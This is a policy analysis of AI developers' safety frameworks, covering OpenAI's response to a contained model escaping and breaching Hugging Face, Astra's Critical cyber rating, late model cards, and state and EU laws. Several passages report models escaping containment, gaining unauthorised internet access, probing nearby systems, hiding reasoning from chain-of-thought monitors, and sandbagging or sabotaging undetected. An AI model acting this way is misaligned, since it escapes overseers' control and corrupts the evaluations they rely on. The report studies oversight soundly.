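The unreleased model matters more because it was more capable. The framework covers significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier. If OpenAI had forecast that this model would reach Critical, the framework would have required extra safeguards during development. OpenAI seems not to have made that forecast. Constantin reported chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated the capabilities of the model that escaped, and so was not running monitoring on it.

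State officials complained instead about poor containment and monitoring. The Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated 4 August, says that OpenAI failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated. California sued in November, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes. Both allegations could be true whether the models were High or Critical.

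### The evidence on Astra

On 7 August OpenAI had only a few days of test results and some expert assessments, and said it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that it did, and published these results in support.

| Test | Astra's result | Bearing on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, on building exploits for known flaws | 100% | Weak, because the flaws were already known and Astra might have seen the answers in training |
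| An internal version with 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser | Far more successes than GPT-5.6 Sol, with far less output, plus two zero-days that Astra found and used | Direct evidence of zero-day exploits, in one program |
| Expert-led test on a hardened browser | A working attack that took Astra from the browser to the computer running it | Direct evidence against a hardened target |
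| Expert-led test on a hardened operating system | Full control of the machine, starting from an ordinary user account | Direct evidence of a very severe exploit |

The last result is close to what Johnston had suggested in July that a model might need to demonstrate. OpenAI did not specify which of the two conditions Astra had met, but its plain-language summary follows the first. OpenAI named only a few targets in the published tests, so they do not by themselves show that Astra could do the same in "many" critical systems. OpenAI could have relied on the word "many" to avoid the Critical rating, but it drew the more cautious conclusion. That is reasonable, since a flaw in a common browser or operating system can expose a great many machines.

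OpenAI used the threshold's April 2025 wording and gave Astra the rating with the heaviest obligations, which counts against any suggestion that it fitted the threshold to the model. However, it compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the comparisons do not show how close the unreleased model in the breach had come to the same threshold.

### Whether OpenAI halted development

Early news reports connected the August slowdown with the framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted the commitment to pause at Critical and called this the first time the company had paused aspects of development over safety. But OpenAI's own posts describe something narrower than the halt the framework requires.

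During the two-week pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both the breach and Astra's possible rating as reasons for slowing down. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused certain training, including some of Astra's, "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident". Neither post gives the dates of the pause. If it began soon after the disclosure, it was largely over by 7 August, and OpenAI cannot have imposed it because of Astra's rating.

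From 7 August, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements. OpenAI said that by 18 August "some Astra training and evaluations" met them, while "a significant number" of other workloads remained on hold. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

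Whether this complied with the rule depends on when the duty to halt began. If OpenAI had to halt as soon as it could not rule out Critical, the duty began on the night of 6 August, and any Astra training after that was allowed only if the company had already specified its Critical standard. If the duty required a finding that Astra had reached the threshold, it began on an unpublished date no later than 1 September. If OpenAI had specified the standard by then, it never had to halt.

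The framework's wording better supports the second reading. It applies the halt to models that reach the threshold, and a separate passage covers those that OpenAI expects to reach it. On that reading OpenAI probably complied, but to confirm it, outsiders would need to know when the Safety Advisory Group made its finding and when the company settled the standard. OpenAI should have both dates on file.

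### Whether it published a Critical standard before release

OpenAI described Astra's safeguards in several posts before the launch. These are the passages that come closest to a standard.

| Date | What OpenAI required | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Isolated testing, restricted network and tool access, stronger protection of the model's weights, and monitoring of all Astra agents | How well each control had to work |
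| 18 August | Stronger isolation of research work, an alert within 30 minutes of the system noticing worrying activity, and a pause if staff could not clear the most serious alerts within 30 minutes | Protection against misuse by customers |
| 1 September | Safeguards that "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra for the attacks in the threshold, and that rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself | What success rate counts as robust, and how fast is rapid |

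OpenAI did not present any of these as its Critical standard. Before the release, it never published a counterpart to the appendix on High models to explain what Critical safeguards must achieve against misuse, misalignment and theft. The post of 1 September comes closest, but OpenAI published it two days before the launch and announced in it that Astra's safeguards were good enough, so nobody outside the company could have known the requirement before learning that Astra had met it. The full system card came out with the model, which was also too late to set out the standard in advance.

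OpenAI may still have followed its rule, because the framework requires it to specify a standard but does not mention publishing one. The company may have an internal document with clear pass marks. OpenAI wrote that it restarted the large training run after putting "new safety and security requirements" in place, which suggests at least part of such a document existed by 28 August.

OpenAI also released Astra without updating its Preparedness Framework, which it had expected to do first. It announced on 18 August that it would "evolve" the framework, but its post on 1 September still linked to the April 2025 version. On 28 September OpenAI was "working on a framework" for safety cases, structured arguments about risk that it thought developers should have to write before they continue training. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no revised Preparedness Framework between 7 October and 9 November,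 and none was publicly known by early December.

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of its concerns were theoretical. That is a fair reason to rewrite the framework, but it does not explain the missing standard. OpenAI had rewritten its definition of Critical cyber capability in April 2025 and could have added the safeguards during the following sixteen months. It had set an expectation rather than made a promise, so missing it was more a failure of planning than a breach of the rules.

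One benefit of the delay is that OpenAI could not have loosened the framework to let Astra through. But whoever writes the new version will know Astra's results. When OpenAI publishes that version, critics should compare any Critical standard it contains with the requirements from August and September 2026.

### "Sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI said on 1 September that it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The framework uses the same test for High models and does not quantify it. OpenAI supported its claim with these comparisons, the last from its *Safety overview* (2026).

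| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing forbidden cyber requests despite jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Trying to break into nearby systems instead of solving a very hard task, without production safeguards | 56% of tests | Never |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks | Baseline | About half as many flags |

The improvement over Sol is large, but the framework does not judge a model by whether it is safer than the last one. Astra can also do more damage when a safeguard fails. It still complied with 8.5% of the requests in the jailbreak test. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10). Real attempts are not independent, and refusal is only one layer of protection. OpenAI also runs classifiers to detect misuse and applies stricter limits to accounts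 it considers risky. Its claim therefore depends on how well the layers work together, which the refusal rate does not measure.

The second row is most relevant to the breach because OpenAI based that test on what happened in July. A model that never misbehaves in such a test may still misbehave elsewhere, particularly if it recognises the test.

Monitoring, OpenAI's second defence against harmful actions by the model itself, is the weak point. OpenAI monitors, among other things, the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI disclosed in the overview that Astra was better than Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

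OpenAI replied that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. It regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an extra one. This argument is reasonable, but it makes the case for release depend more on alignment tests, which would be misleading if a model could hide its intentions. OpenAI's framework already covered High or Critical models that can undermine their safeguards. It lists, as a potential response, requiring the case for the safeguards to hold up despite that ability.

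OpenAI also said its retrospective testing showed that July's production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. This reassures customers more than it addresses the critics' concerns, because the breach happened inside the company during a test with reduced safeguards, and the requirements that the Critical rules add to the High ones apply mainly during development.

### What OpenAI gave up

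The delays and restrictions OpenAI accepted are the best evidence that it took the threshold seriously. A spokesperson told Forlini that Astra was late by "a certain number of weeks", partly because of the pause after the breach and partly because the company had taken extra time over safety. OpenAI put its largest training run on hold, monitored every use of Astra with tools from 7 August, and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. It also voluntarily told the White House about the delay, as an official confirmed to Axios.

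OpenAI initially gave Astra's most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Limiting access reduces the risk of misuse without relying on the model to refuse every bad request. OpenAI planned to widen access later through a programme for defenders, and accepted that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

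OpenAI said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune, although its own post named the breach as one of two developments behind them. The motive has little bearing on whether the safeguards work, but it matters for judging the framework, because a company that slowed down after a public embarrassment has not shown that it would slow down because of a test result alone.

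OpenAI later held back other models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to EconoTimes. The company said demanding stronger evidence slows its releases but gives it more confidence in proceeding.

Outsiders have little reason to suspect that OpenAI chose its criterion after testing GPT-6.1 Astra, since a company adjusting its standards to suit itself would have passed the model. When a later model narrowly passes, outsiders will need to know what the standards were and when OpenAI set them.

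### The rules in November 2026

OpenAI's fullest account of its current rules is *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. It divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release. EconoTimes reported the main requirements:

- A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.
- OpenAI trains models without live internet access, and has teams of its own models try to break out of the research environment.
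- If a research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically.
- A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and also stops the output of the most capable research models if it fails itself.
- Before employees use a model more widely, OpenAI tests its behaviour and checks that monitors can detect unsafe actions.

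These rules restrict research more tightly than the framework does, and the July breach happened during research. OpenAI has already had to use some of them. It paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after its monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was the second pause in three months. Containment had failed again less than three weeks after Astra's release, despite the tighter controls, but this time OpenAI detected the problem itself. In July it had learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

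The November rules describe what OpenAI does now, and the company can change them without amending the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 framework is still the only public document that sets the Critical thresholds and the duty to halt. OpenAI has since rated two more models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Critical for cyber, and rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes.

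A model reaches the next level of self-improvement, also Critical, if it can fully automate AI research. The framework again requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified a standard, and again leaves that standard blank. OpenAI could still publish it before it has a model that reaches this level.

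## Safety reports that came late, were thin or were not published

OpenAI published a full system card on the day it released GPT-6 Astra, so critics could immediately compare the results with the company's framework. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It published a first model card 22 days after the release and the first results under its Frontier Safety Framework 34 days after the release.

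A safety report published on launch day records the developer's test results, and how it interpreted the threshold it applied to them, as of that date. Until a report appears, the developer can rerun a test, move a pass mark or change its interpretation without leaving a public trace. In March 2025 Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* made the more basic complaint that, without a model card, nobody outside Google could tell whether it had run any safety tests. Google was advertising its model as better than those of rivals, which had recently warned that their own models were close to helping people build biological weapons.

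A developer that publishes its safety report late loses the easiest way to show that it kept to its criterion. But the delay does not prove that the criterion changed. Staff may have settled it months before launch and then spent weeks on editing, legal review and removing details that would help an attacker.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google opens the model to the public as an "experimental" release. |
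| 2 April | Google tells Fortune that a safety report is "forthcoming". |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card without framework results. |
| 28 April | Google expands the card to 17 pages and adds results. |
| 9 May | Google updates the card for a newer version and replaces some earlier results. |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer technical report. |
| 29 August | Sixty UK lawmakers accuse Google of breaking its safety commitments. |

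Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave the company's explanation on 3 April. According to TIME, she said Google uses experimental releases to give limited access, collect feedback and improve a model before its production launch, and would publish the model card at that launch. Doshi said that Google had already run safety tests.

Days earlier, Google had opened the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. That is many more people than the small group on which a company might reasonably try a product first. Google also did not need to wait for a finished model before writing the card. The scores in the April card came from the 25 March version, and Google later confirmed in a footnote that the "Preview" model in that card was the "Experimental" model from March. Google could have published whatever results it had at launch.

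The "experimental" label can also postpone a model card indefinitely if the duty to publish one begins only at the production launch. According to a footnote in *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index, Gemini 2.0 Pro "was released as an experimental model only", so under that rule its card would never have been due.

The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has seven pages and a cover. It includes routine content-safety scores but no results from the framework's tests, which it lists among those Google had run. Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon".

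Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology suggested two explanations (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google might not have finished its safety testing before the release, or it might have finished and adopted a policy of withholding the results until all its users had the model. Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate".

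### Whether the framework tests came before the launch

Google's wording is consistent with Bankston's first explanation, at least for the tests of dangerous capabilities. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who said that Google had completed "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before the release. In the April card, Google listed both separately from the framework tests.

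The April card implied that the framework tests came before release by listing them among evaluations "held prior to release". In the 9 May version of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google removed the words "prior to release" from that passage and moved the framework tests from the list to a separate sentence. Google added that its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a Critical Capability Level. It gave no date for the tests of Gemini 2.5 itself.

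These edits may have an innocent explanation. By May the card covered two versions of the model, so "prior to release" had become ambiguous, and even in April the phrase could have meant the release of the Preview. But the record is also consistent with Google launching the model based on its predecessor's results and running the framework tests afterwards.

Google's framework might have allowed that. If a model stays under an alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. It also tests after "exceptional capability jumps". Google advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", which may or may not count as such a jump. The dates of the tests would show whether Google needed to rely on its assumption about models developed between rounds.

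### What the delayed results contained

Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached one alert threshold, the one for Cyber Uplift Level 1, at which a model makes high-impact cyberattacks at least ten times cheaper than with 2024 tools. On Google's broadest set of hacking challenges, the March version solved 6 of 8 easy ones, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google judged the model to be below Level 1 because it still failed most of the hard challenges, but thought that revised versions could reach that level within the next few months. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

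An alert does not block a release under Google's framework, so disclosing this one in March would probably not have changed the launch. But security staff at other organisations would have learned then that a model already in public use had triggered an alert. Instead, they found out no earlier than 28 April. They still could not check the judgment, because Google does not publish the score that triggers the alert.

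The biology result raises more directly the question of whether the criterion was set after testing. The threshold quoted in the card is met if a model can "significantly assist" a poorly resourced attacker, substantially increasing that person's ability to cause mass casualties. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached it because the model did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". That is a harder test to meet, since a model that gets an amateur past two obstacles out of five may assist significantly without completely enabling progress. The public first saw this interpretation together with the result it was used to judge, though Google may have adopted it long before testing the model. Google also had other grounds for reassurance, since users could already get many of the same answers from Gemini 2.0.

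Google also replaced the file each time it revised the card. The March model's automated content-safety scores, all measured against the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, differ between earlier and later copies.

| Measure | Card of 16 April | Card of 9 May |
|---|---|---|
| Change in rule violations, text | −3.6% | −7.0% |
| Change in rule violations, images | −4.2% | −0.8% |
| Change in rule violations, several languages | −2.1% | −2.14% |
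| Change in following instructions safely | +12.6% | +4.3% |

Google said it had improved the tests, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. It also recalculated the model's results on AI research tasks using METR's method and replaced the model's stealth and situational awareness scores with results from newer tests. Google disclosed these changes, and they may all be improvements, but anyone checking the later card for what Google knew in March will find numbers it calculated afterwards.

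### How much depends on the word "deployment"

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, organised the lawmakers' letter. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that the signatories wanted Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible. They argued that calling such a model experimental did not release Google from its obligations.

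Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It said its models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", the government's AI Security Institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. Google also told TIME that the institute had received the model only after the release on 25 March. Both statements can be true, because the first does not include the date of the checks.

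The Seoul text from the UK and Republic of Korea governments does not define "deployment". The table shows the disputed promises under both possible meanings. General availability came some time after 9 May, when Google said it was still to come.

| Promise | If deployment began on 25 March | If deployment began at general availability |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deploying | Google complied if its internal tests amounted to a risk assessment | Google complied, since it had published framework results by then |
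| Consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | The UK institute's findings came too late for the launch decision | The findings may have come in time |
| Explain whether governments and other outsiders take part | No difference | No difference |
| Report publicly on capabilities and risks | No difference, because the text sets no deadline | No difference |

The definition therefore matters a good deal for testing before release, but hardly at all for late or missing disclosure. Even under the stricter definition, Google can defend its record on outside testing, because "as appropriate" leaves the choice largely to the developer. The Seoul text also refers to a company's "home government", which for Google is the US government. In a separate report on its compliance with a G7 code of conduct, Google wrote only that it "may use" additional outside evaluators. But Google had already given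 the UK institute earlier Gemini models, and a government tester that receives a model after the public does cannot influence the decision to release it.

The critics' best point is that Google broke the third promise, to explain the role of outsiders. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* calls this an explicit breach, and says Google broke the spirit of the promise to assess risks. In April, Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about government testing. Its expanded card mentioned outside testers without naming them, and PauseAI found no names in the technical reports that followed. Google named Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and the UK institute only when TIME asked in August. The promise has no deadline, so Google can say that it has now kept it, but it went five months without doing so.

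At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for significant new "public releases" more powerful than the current industry frontier. Calling the model "experimental" is a weaker excuse under this older promise, because free access for everyone is a public release in any ordinary sense, and Google advertised the model as ahead of the frontier. The promise also set no deadline, unlike some later laws, but that is a weak defence because most people who heard the promise would have expected the report to arrive with the model.

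The lawmakers also asked Google to commit to a timetable for future reports and to publish the exact dates of outside tests. If reports were due on launch day, staff might rush the tests or the writing. Google could avoid most of that risk by publishing its pass marks and how it interprets each threshold at or before launch, and the full results a few weeks later. The criteria should need no extra writing time if the company had settled them before testing.

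### Other releases

Google was not the only company to release a model with an incomplete public record. GPT-4o's card had been even later, at 87 days.

| Release | Launch | First report | What was missing | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | Early February 2025 | 25 February | Any card for about three weeks | More testing before wider access |
| Meta Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | By 9 April | Length and detail | None in the press coverage |
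| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | Ratings under the Preparedness Framework | "Not a frontier model" |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Card dated 20 August | Any report at launch | None in the press coverage |

OpenAI first offered deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, to subscribers on its $200-a-month Pro plan. The petition *Demand for Immediate Release of OpenAI's Deep Research System Card* complained that the company had promised to publish the card only when it widened access. OpenAI published it on the day it opened the tool to its $20-a-month subscribers. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had completed its framework tests and governance reviews before the Pro launch, then tested further for selected risks before the wider release.

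OpenAI was in a better position than Google because it stated that it had run the framework tests before the launch. It had also given Transformer some information about the tests on request. But a subscription price does little to stop a determined attacker, so the smaller audience did not weaken the case for publishing a card on launch day. OpenAI's rating of the tool strengthened that case, because it was Medium in all four risk categories, one step below a rating that would have blocked the launch.

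Anyone checking that decision today could easily use the wrong criteria, because the web copy of the February card contains a table of thresholds that match the framework OpenAI published in April, including one for a fivefold speedup in AI research. The surrounding text still uses the old scale from Low to Critical and refers to persuasion, which the table omits. The mistake looks harmless. OpenAI probably inserted the wrong table when it moved the card to a new website, since the sentence before the table introduces a list of risks and remedies that the card goes on to discuss.

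OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 did not need a safety report because it was not a frontier model. It said its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. The voluntary commitments partly support this argument. The Seoul text defines frontier AI as systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and the White House promise covered only models that moved beyond the frontier.

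The timing is slightly awkward, because o3 and o4-mini came out two days after GPT-4.1, although OpenAI was already selling other reasoning models. The larger problem is that "frontier" is a relative term, while capability thresholds are absolute. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon is no safer because a better model exists. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, for which it had published ratings. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that the public could not know whether GPT-4.1 had crossed a threshold that GPT-4o had not.

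GPT-4.1 probably had not reached the High level in OpenAI's framework. Deep research, which ran on an early version of o3, was rated no higher than Medium, and GPT-4.1 was weaker than o3 on many tests. OpenAI could have made this argument in a page, with supporting scores. It first offered GPT-4.1 only to developers, through its API. When the model reached ChatGPT in May, the company also opened a Safety Evaluations Hub with some of its scores, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. The hub was better than publishing nothing, but it did not replace a determination under the framework.

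Meta's report on Llama 4 was prompt but thin. Kahn and Nolan compared its length and detail with Google's first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, which had no framework results. Readers cannot tell from such a report which criterion a company applied, even if it is published promptly. The omission matters more for Llama 4 than for Gemini because people can download Llama 4's weights, and Meta cannot withdraw them if a later test goes badly.

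TIME reported on 29 August that xAI, which had also signed the Seoul commitments, had not yet released a safety report for Grok 4. xAI's model card is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch, so either TIME overlooked it or xAI published it after that date.

### Whether reporting has improved

Google reported results faster later in the Gemini 2.5 series. On 9 May it updated the model card for a version with the date 6 May in its name, a gap of three days compared with 34 for the first results. The update included new benchmark and content-safety scores, but Google repeated only some of the framework's cybersecurity tests and relied on the March model's results for the framework's other areas.

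In 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra with system cards, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4.6. Both companies had also published cards with their main models in the spring of 2025. The products OpenAI has released without cards are mostly ones it treated as special cases, most recently the "Pro" versions of its models, which cost more and take longer to answer.

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, but the system card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) reported that they could find no public safety tests of GPT-5.4 Pro, which they thought was probably the best system in the world for many risky tasks, including biological research. They had first noticed the gap with an earlier release, after accidentally spending $6,000 to run a biology benchmark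 on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper Thinking version. GPT-5.2 Pro did markedly better, and they then found that it had no system card of its own either.

The two revised their account after readers corrected part of it. A Pro version is probably the same underlying model with added software that generates several lines of reasoning and selects the best. For that reason, OpenAI had referred readers of its o3-pro release to the o3 card. In its GPT-5 card, it called its tests of the standard version "strong proxies" for the Pro version.

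That argument is reasonable when the standard model is far below a threshold, but weaker when it is near one. OpenAI recognised this with GPT-5, running its biology tests on the Pro version too because the standard version was close to High. It may have done the same for GPT-5.4 Pro without publishing the results. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had said of o3-pro that if the company skips a full assessment because it expects little difference, it should just say so. Mahajan and the co-author considered it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's existing safeguards also cover it. They were concerned that outsiders no longer had a measurement of how close the best available system was to a dangerous level.

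They recommended that a team of one to three people at an existing organisation quickly test important models after release, whether or not the developer has published anything. They thought this would be especially useful for Chinese models with downloadable weights, and were helping to evaluate one, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Such tests can show what a model can do, but not what criterion its developer applied.

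Google had published a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro by the time Mahajan and a co-author compared the leading models, but their comparison does not show whether the card appeared at launch. There is therefore good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic reported promptly on their main models in 2026, while the evidence for Google is incomplete. This evidence does not cover xAI, Meta or the leading Chinese developers, so showing that the whole industry has improved would also require the launch and report dates for their 2026 models.

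## What outside reviewers and the law can check

Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they launch a model, if the model is big enough to be covered by the law. Google published its first framework results for Gemini 2.5 Pro 34 days after launch, a delay that could lead to a fine if the model were launched today.

An outsider needs a developer's dated internal records to check whether it chose its criterion before it had the results, because publishing on time does not show that order. Reviewers invited by the company may see some of these records, on the company's terms. The European Commission has had the power to demand them since August 2026, and auditors will gain access under an Illinois law from 2028.

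### What an invited reviewer sees

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes in unusual detail how such a review works. Anthropic gave METR the complete report on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages it cut from the public version, along with a draft of its internal critique. METR asked for more information on over two dozen points.

Anthropic said it made four of the cuts to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR agreed that publishing the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without helping the public understand the risk much better, though it thought the company could have released part of one.

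Some of the private answers changed METR's assessment. For example, Anthropic disclosed that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 had probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included such information in the report.

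Anthropic chose the subject of the review by writing the claims that METR assessed. METR chose its own questions about those claims and added evidence from its own tests. It did not examine when Anthropic had set its criteria, but it found that Anthropic had never said, even roughly, how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would contradict its conclusion that the model had no dangerous goals.

METR began its review on 11 February, six days after the model's launch, so it could not influence the release decision. But Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's draft, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. METR relied partly on the model's record since launch, as it had in its review of the automated-research risks.

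METR and Anthropic had a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review. METR reworded only one minor point, about the model's training. Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed a veto. In future reviews, METR wants companies to be able to redact sensitive details but not to block the whole review.

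Outside testers who receive a model before launch, as METR did with o3, have a better chance of influencing the company's decision, but they do not learn the company's pass marks from their tests either.

### What the four sets of rules require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and place most of their duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold for severe harm.

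The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Its Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show compliance in other ways. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant companies have signed the Code.

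The table draws on AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the RAISE Act as published by the New York State Senate (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The information on EU fines comes from Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
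|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Framework | Publish one and comply with it | The same, with more detail | The same as California | Adopt one, implement it and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Changes | Publish material changes and a justification within 30 days | The same | The same | Record each change and the reason, and send the new text to the AI Office within five business days |
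| Report at release | Public, no later than launch | The same | The same | To the AI Office by launch, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Independent audit of compliance | None | None | Every year | None, though outsiders must usually test the model |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

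In each of the three states, only the attorney general can sue for breaches of these duties. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so bad publicity may well be the stronger deterrent. New York originally planned maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The state laws would settle some of the earlier disputes about late and missing reports. A developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to others, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Google would have difficulty arguing that its "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was mainly for evaluation, because the model was open to the general public. OpenAI could no longer skip a report for a model like GPT-4.1 just because a better model existed, since the legal definition of a frontier model depends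 on computing power. A new version of an existing model needs its own report only if the developer has "substantially modified" it, and developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide that.

The public learns much less about models that a company uses only in-house. In California, large developers send summaries of their risk assessments for in-house use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the law exempts these summaries from public-records requests.

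Lawmakers in all three states have considered independent audits. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 included annual audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law has none. New York also dropped audits from its final text, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports. A bill to add outside verification went to a New York Senate committee in May 2026 (Smith Moses, 2026).

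Illinois kept the audit, and its House passed the bill by 110 votes to none (LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, 2026). The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though it can insist that the auditor read them on its premises. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied and describes any material deviations. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

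### Which changes the laws allow

None of the three states sets a minimum standard for thresholds or has to approve changes to them. Developers there may loosen their frameworks as much as they like if they publish the new text with a justification. The EU can object to the substance of a change, because the developer must show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

| Change | State laws | EU Code |
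|---|---|---|
| Loosening a published threshold or safeguard | Allowed, with a public justification within 30 days if the change is material | Allowed if the risk remains acceptable, with reasons to the AI Office |
| Lowering a pass mark that is not in the framework | Allowed without notice, unless the framework forbids it | Allowed, but the developer must still justify the release to the AI Office |
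| Reinterpreting unchanged wording | No notice needed, but a wrong interpretation may breach the duty to comply | No separate notice, but the developer must still justify the release |
| Treating a new version as a minor update | Depends on the developer's own test for substantial modification | Allowed unless the new version materially undermines the existing case for safety |
| Publishing the safety report after launch | Not allowed | No fixed deadline for the public, only for the AI Office |

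The biggest gap in the state laws concerns pass marks and interpretations, which caused many of the disputes over the 2025 and 2026 releases. A developer must describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, but it does not have to publish the scores that count as a warning or the dates of its tests. SB 53 also does not define a "material" modification, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out, so a developer could decide that a changed footnote is too small to announce.

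New York could close part of this gap without a new law. A new office in its Department of Financial Services will be able to require further reporting or publication, which could include test dates.

### OpenAI's legal and voluntary frameworks

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers the company's legal duties in the EU and California, while its Preparedness Framework remains voluntary. OpenAI says the two may define catastrophic risk differently, and that the voluntary one doesn't depend on the legal limits for computing power.

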